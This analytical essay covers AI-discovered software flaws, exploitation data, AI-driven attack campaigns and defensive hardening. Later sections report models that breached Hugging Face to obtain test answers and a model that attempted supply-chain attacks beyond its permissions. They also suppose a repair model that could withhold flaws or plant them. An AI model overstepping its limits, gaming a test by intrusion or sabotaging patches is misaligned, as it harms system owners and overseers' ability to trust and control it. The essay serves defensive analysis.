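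These counts don't measure harm. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one server or a million. An attacker who switches from an old flaw to a new one also adds to the year's count, even if the number of victims stays the same.

### Two of Anthropic's 442 flaws

VulnCheck knows of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. At the 1.4% rate for CVEs in general, we would expect about six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20, which suggests that these CVEs are attacked less often, but the comparison rests on a handful of cases.

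VulnCheck's explanation is that the flaws were of little use to attackers, which is true of most flaws, whoever finds them. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attackers had already exploited two of the 622 flaws Microsoft fixed that month. But *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the exploited share of AI-discovered flaws in general at about 1%, close to the overall rate, so flaws found by AI are not obviously less useful to attackers than others.

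The other explanation is that users installed the fixes in time. Mosk found that attackers exploited no more of the Glasswing members' flaws after disclosures doubled, which fits either explanation. Decoy servers could help show which is right. If attackers keep trying a flaw that most real machines no longer have, the fix probably prevented some break-ins. If nobody tries it even on unpatched machines, the flaw was probably never of much use to attackers. Some of the 442 are also too new to judge, because half of exploited flaws take more than 80 days to attract an attack.

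### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had shut down a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that used its models. The campaign ran about 80 to 90% autonomously, according to *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026). Anthropic could stop it because the spies were using its own service.

The best-documented attacks of 2026 used ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer released in July for authorised penetration tests. The user connects a separate AI model and sets a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents then works through the attack, from surveying the target to copying its data. According to an FBI notice summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026), attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and it lets people with minimal skill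 attack many targets at once.

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed break-ins between late September and early October. The FBI says attackers using ARTEX took personal data on about 67,000 people from the country's financial institutions. The evidence for AI's role is unusually direct because the security firm CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session records from the attackers' servers. The attackers mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in support.

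In October, attackers got into the Microsoft accounts of companies that used a backup service from ConnectWise, an IT management firm. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group first spent four days guessing passwords at eight organisations, failing more than 151,000 times without getting in. The next day it turned to the backup service, which customers had already given access to their accounts.

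Storm-0940 reached more than 2,250 customer environments through that service. Microsoft did not say how many the group compromised, and reaching an environment does not mean stealing anything from it. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's targeting failed, but that in several cases the group went from choosing a target to gaining high-level control in less than three hours. People were still involved. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes a human operator steering scripted tools, which Huntress considers consistent with Microsoft's account.

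Ransomware attackers also used AI agents, with a person approving the steps. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) estimates that the attackers targeted 62 organisations.

Vehent points out that the ARTEX campaigns needed neither zero-days nor the best models. The Korean banks' services gave out records without properly checking who was entitled to them, a mistake that testers have been reporting for twenty years. Fixing Windows or Firefox would not have helped, but a bank that searched its own systems with a strong model might have found the problem. V4.1 Flash scored high in Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws, so the attackers probably had a more capable model than they needed.

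The spread of ARTEX shows how little a developer can do once a tool is public. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, after the attacks became public, but copies kept circulating. Early in November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live, publicly visible control consoles. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported that researchers had identified 8,427 by December, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the consoles may belong to legitimate testers, and the two counts may use different methods.

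### What happened in "Black October"

Security experts gave this name to October 2026 after a run of alarming disclosures and attacks. AI's part in them varied a great deal.

The most serious disclosure was the pair of roughly ten-year-old PHP flaws, discovered by AI, that set off the rush to patch. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that CISA had seen no exploitation around 21 October. On 26 October, CISA listed the flaws as exploited and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner, reported attacks using these flaws on its own security products where customers had left the management pages open to the internet (The Hacker News' *Attackers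 Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026)).

The PHP case comes close to what early access is supposed to prevent. Defenders found the flaws first, but attackers were using them within days of the leak. The evidence links AI to the discovery, but there is much weaker evidence that the attackers also used it, and a skilled person might not have needed it once the details had leaked.

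GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code, had a flaw with the maximum severity rating. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers exploited it against the makers of Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes only an attempt. Alpine's administrators rebuilt the server and discovered that updating GitLab alone had not removed the flaw, which was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on, so administrators can install an update and still be vulnerable.

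The month also included the ARTEX attacks, where AI's role is clearest, incidents that Lake attributes to plain human error, and others in which a model acted without instruction. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, describes growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" that could disable large parts of the internet. Nothing on that scale followed in October. The computer scientist Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up. Yang thought automatic patching might eventually correct this.

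### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3.

After Black October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" describes a period in which the software industry has to change how it works, at great expense. He still thinks harm requires several things to go wrong together. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if someone visits the attacker's page. He also argues that the disruption so far has mostly affected those who run large digital products, while public infrastructure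 has kept working.

His original evidence was weaker than it looked, because some attacks had not yet come to light. According to the FBI, attackers were already using ARTEX in August, but the Korean banks began to disclose their break-ins only in late September.

Few attacks in the autumn would also be weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been openly released in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Mozilla, Microsoft and others had spent months repairing flaws that an open Mythos Preview could have helped attackers find in the spring. If the early-access programmes worked, the later release would do less damage, and someone looking only at that damage might conclude that the programmes had been unnecessary. But Lambert is right that the people who predicted disaster expected something visible, and the attacks known so far fall well short of it.

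### Do attackers need new flaws?

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests that attackers might not rush to find zero-days with AI because ordinary criminals want easy money, and flaws that are years old still give them access. Sanabria saw attackers using AI to write better scam messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but saw little sign that they were commonly using it to create zero-days.

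Evidence from decoy servers supports this. According to Zero Day Clock, attackers in the first week of September were still trying flaws added to the CVE catalogue in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre tested ARTEX on an outdated GitLab server, and the tool took it over in 35 minutes for €2 (YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026)). At that price, an attack is worth trying on thousands of neglected machines.

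If Sanabria is right, AI has so far helped attackers more by saving labour than by revealing new flaws. Defenders would then gain more in the short run from installing old patches and checking who can see which records than from finding another thousand flaws. That would weaken the case for early access as a remedy for today's attacks, but not as preparation for later ones. Sanabria, writing on 16 September, before the Korean break-ins became public, expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack. The PHP attacks also show that criminals will exploit a new flaw within days when someone else has found it.

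### What undetected attacks could hide

We know the most about careless attacks. CrowdStrike found the Korean attackers' records on their own servers, and Check Point studied ARTEX through consoles its users had left exposed. The FBI also says ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic. A spy who ran an open-weight model offline, found one zero-day and used it against one ministry probably wouldn't appear in any of these reports.

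Zero-days typically stayed hidden for years in RAND's study, so a few months without a visible surge is weak evidence that attackers aren't finding them. Even large thefts can be hard to detect. Vehent notes that no single request in the Korean bank attacks looked abnormal, and that investigators detected the theft only by comparing many requests from different places.

Official lists also miss attacks that others have seen. An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free medical-records program. On 8 November VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it and then set up decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. On 4 December CISA's catalogue still listed none of the eight, so a clinic that relied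 on it to decide what to patch first would have had no warning.

The same case suggests that the rise in exploited flaws may partly reflect better detection. VulnCheck added all eight to its own catalogue because it had decoys in place to detect the attacks. If security companies monitor more software each year, their counts will rise even when attackers do nothing new.

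## Does hardening hold against stronger models, and against AI acting on its own?

A repaired flaw stays repaired however strong the attacker's model is. But a stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders may soon need another head start even after using one well. Programmers had searched the Linux kernel for decades, yet its maintainers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, according to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne attributed the growing danger to flaws that people had tolerated for too long, not to new kinds of attack. If he is right, each round of repairs leaves fewer flaws for the next model to find, unless the supply is practically endless.

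### How fast models improve

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without help, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

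In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Results from METR, a research nonprofit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general.

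If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows about 2.8-fold in a year, compared with about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a maintainer who needs all of the 135 days that Anthropic allows for fixing a flaw will finish repairing the flaws one model found when the best models can already handle tasks almost twice as long.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further its ability extends. The acceleration doesn't depend on any single earlier model, because leaving one out moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A model that can complete longer tasks won't necessarily find more flaws. If most flaws take an expert an hour to find, a model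 that can complete two-day tasks may not find many more of them.

Capability can also jump without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

Early access periods for newer models have sometimes been much shorter than Project Glasswing's. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "over the coming days". GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the top American models had averaged 76.2% in July. It was also OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" on its cyber risk scale. A model reaches that level if it can build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human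 help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Ordinary customers got the model with its safeguards on, so approved defenders kept some advantage over them. If open-weight developers again need about five months to catch up, anyone could download a comparable model around February 2027. Defenders therefore get a new head start with each frontier model, but they have to repeat the work of finding flaws, fixing them and installing the patches before it ends.

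### A better-defended network falls

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test than "The Last Ones", with stronger security and no planted route. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for ordinary business, management and research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and has to gain administrative control of the research area.

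GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

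Besides using known methods, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This complicates Horne's view that AI merely exposes old weaknesses, since a defender who had blocked every known method of attack might still have been breached.

But the network lacked several things a well-run company would have. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. Automated software guarded the individual computers, but no security team watched the network and nobody, human or AI, responded to an attack. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well on simulated machines. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

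Zero Energy's lack of a security team matters a great deal, because 15 hours is long enough for people to notice something. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, with an average success rate of 100% against 85%. It was hardly any better at avoiding detection, at 52% against 51%, a skill that was not needed against Zero Energy.

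The computers in Zero Energy also ran software from before September 2026, so they lacked the roughly 2,400 fixes that Microsoft released in September and October. The result is strong evidence that good network design alone doesn't stop these models, but weak evidence about whether the year's fixes would have stopped them.

Some of the other differences make real networks easier to attack. Companies have employees whom an attacker can deceive, forgotten old machines, and setup mistakes of their own. Most also rely on cloud services, which the range didn't include. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, so the most carefully defended systems may still hold, at least against that model, but few organisations have such systems.

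### Removing what produces the flaws

If each new model reveals another batch of flaws, maintainers who repair them one at a time may never catch up. Suppose every new model reveals 1,000 flaws in a program, and maintainers can repair 700 before attackers get a comparable model. Each model then leaves 300 flaws unrepaired, and after four models attackers have 1,200 to exploit. Now suppose 70% of the flaws are memory errors, and programmers redesign the program so that it can't have them. Each new model then reveals only 300 flaws, and the same maintainers can repair them all in less than half the time they have before attackers catch up.

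The numbers of flaws and repairs are invented, but 70% is close to the real share of memory errors among serious flaws. The table compares ordinary repair with ways of removing whole groups of flaws or making them harder to reach.

| Measure | What it removes | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one flaw | That flaw | A maintainer's time, plus installation | Any other flaw |
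| Memory-safe language | Most memory errors | Rewriting old code, or waiting for new code to replace it | Missing permission checks and other mistakes of logic |
| Formal verification | Any behaviour that breaks the written specification | Years of specialist work | Mistakes in the specification, the hardware or the settings |
| Isolation | Routes from one system to another | Rearranging networks, less convenience | Attacks through the connections that remain |
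| Smaller attack surface | Services that outsiders can reach | Lost features or remote access | Attacks through whatever stays exposed |

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which leave this to the programmer. Google has increasingly used memory-safe languages for new code in Android. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although Google left most of the old code in place. This is encouraging because a company can get much of the benefit without rewriting everything, but it took five years, whereas Project Glasswing's head start over GLM-5.3 lasted less than five months.

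Formal verification goes further. Programmers write an exact specification of what the code should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always meets that specification. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers needed about 20 person-years to prove roughly 8,700 lines of C code correct. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and a browser has many millions. If AI made the work a hundred times faster, a million lines would still take about 23 person-years.

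In *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026), the Atlantic Council proposes a task force of government and private experts to help the country's most critical companies adopt formal methods, which it believes would vastly reduce vulnerabilities. For companies that can't afford the full transition, it recommends starting with memory-safe languages. The seL4 figures support starting there and at first using proofs only for small pieces of code on which everything else depends.

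AI could speed up the move to memory-safe languages by translating old code. DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, started a programme in 2024 to turn C into Rust automatically. C programs often let several parts of the code change the same piece of memory, which Rust normally forbids. A translator can keep the old structure by switching off Rust's checks in those places, but the translated program then keeps much of the old danger. To get the full benefit, the translator has to redesign the code without changing what the program does. Automatic checks already pass many wrong patches, which are much smaller changes to test. Translated programs also have to reach users' machines, and much industrial and medical equipment would never get them.

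Isolating that equipment and reducing its attack surface are more practical, because its owner can often do both without the manufacturer. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that owners of industrial equipment often can't meet even a three-day patching deadline, but can control how much of it is reachable from the internet. Disconnecting a machine also protects it from flaws that haven't been found yet, whichever model eventually finds them.

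Few organisations have isolated their networks thoroughly. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that industrial and medical devices often share parts of a network with other business equipment. Zero Energy's network was divided into separate areas and was still compromised, partly because of a single setup mistake. Because isolation can fail this way, there is good reason to use AI to look for setup mistakes as well as flaws in code.

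### Buying time for slower work

These changes take longer than any head start so far. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which three experts wrote for the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, says that controlled access to leading models, export restrictions on hardware and limits on distributing models may slow the spread of offensive capabilities in the meantime. But it says these measures are unlikely to be "comprehensive or durable", because capabilities spread in several ways, including through open-weight models. The paper was published in June, and GLM-5.3 provided evidence for this view two months later.

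Some expect attackers to gain more at first. AI can easily shorten attackers' work, such as finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people. It can't as easily shorten defenders' work, which includes checking alerts, coordinating teams and changing systems without breaking them. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon agrees that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

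The three experts think defenders could gain the advantage in the long run. They imagine AI systems that continuously search for flaws, patch them, watch for intruders and respond, using a shared, up-to-date picture of the network. Attackers would find this hard to match because, unlike defenders, they usually can't see the whole network. AI could also help programmers write secure software in the first place, which would reduce the need for repairs.

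This forecast is a considered judgement rather than a measurement, and the National Academies present it without formal conclusions or recommendations. It also depends on investment and coordination. For example, a hospital that doesn't know which devices are on its network has no inventory for an AI system to work from. The forecast therefore best supports early access as part of a longer effort, in which defenders use the extra months to repair individual flaws and start replacing weak designs.

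### When nobody directs the attack

An AI system that attacks without instructions may itself be the newest model, and then defenders have no head start over it.

The closest real case was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models responsible, including an unreleased prototype, were trying to get the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and stopped the intrusion, largely with its own AI, after the models had reached some internal data and credentials.

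The models were pursuing a goal that people had given them, not hostile aims of their own, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI didn't learn that its models were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

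That delay is a strong argument for hardening in advance. If Hugging Face had already closed the weaknesses that let the models in, nobody would have had to react over a weekend, and it wouldn't have mattered who or what was attacking, or why.

Early access helps much less against AI acting on its own, because the risk begins on the day the model acquires the capability inside the company. If the developer then keeps the model in-house for two months, defenders start two months behind. A government review that delays the first outside access by 30 days would put them another month behind. In July the delay had no end date, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. It gave Hugging Face a place in its trusted access programme only after the attack.

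The developer is the one defender that has the model from the start. A model has to get out of its developer's network before it can attack anyone else's, so hardening that network protects everybody. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stronger network controls, regular automated security tests and better monitoring among the company's responses. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it before staff use it internally. The evaluation protects outsiders only if it detects the problem.

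In July, OpenAI's test environment could reach the internet only through one program that fetched software packages, and the models found a zero-day in that program. Isolation gives little protection when the last connection has a flaw. But a gateway like this can be much smaller than a browser or an operating system, which makes it one of the better candidates for a formal proof.

Hugging Face's response gives some hope that a defender can stop a stronger attacker. Commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was months behind the frontier. The company still finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Knowledge of its own systems probably made up for part of the weaker model's disadvantage, much as the National Academies expect. However,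 the attacking models had a narrow goal, and a model with a destructive goal could have done a lot of damage before anyone stopped it.

Better code also doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a real password. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. The models that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials as well as zero-days. A model could also persuade an employee to grant it access. The useful defences here are short-lived credentials, accounts limited to what their users need, and a second person's approval for dangerous actions. These are hardening too, but a programme that only searches source code for flaws won't produce them.

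### Who checks the repairs?

The model repairing the software might also be untrustworthy. It could leave a flaw out of its report, or write a patch that fixes one flaw and quietly adds another. If many maintainers used the same model, it could do this across much of the world's software.

Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives reason to take this seriously. It reports recent independent tests in which the model went beyond what it had permission to do. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on, so a model that attempts one against maintainers is a worrying choice to repair their code. However, Gooding was writing for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, and OpenAI describes the model as better than its predecessor at respecting the limits of a task. Attempting an attack in a test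 is also different from sabotaging a repair.

Independent review is a partial safeguard and works best for small patches, which a maintainer can read closely. But the bad patches that human experts have caught so far were accidental, and a model could make a deliberately flawed patch look ordinary. Human reviewers are also already the bottleneck in Anthropic's open-source work.

A model from another developer can review far more patches, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose an untrustworthy model hides flaws in ten of 1,000 patches, and a reviewer catches nine. A second reviewer with the same success rate and independent errors would have a 90% chance of catching the tenth, but one with the same blind spots as the first would miss it too. The shared misses in AISLE's tests suggest that maintainers shouldn't assume that different models make independent errors.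 Adding fuzzing and human review would help, because they fail in different ways from a language model.

Reviewing patches can't reveal a flaw that the first model found and withheld. To find one, someone has to search the same code with another model and compare the results. This works only for flaws the second model can find, so the most capable model could still conceal flaws that no other model can find.

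People could use code from an untrustworthy model if the model also wrote a formal proof that the code met its specification, and if people had made sure that the specification covered everything that mattered. The program that checks the proof can be small and well understood, and it accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it. Without a proof, AI translation of old software would require much more trust than AI patching does, because nobody can read a million new lines as carefully as a short patch.
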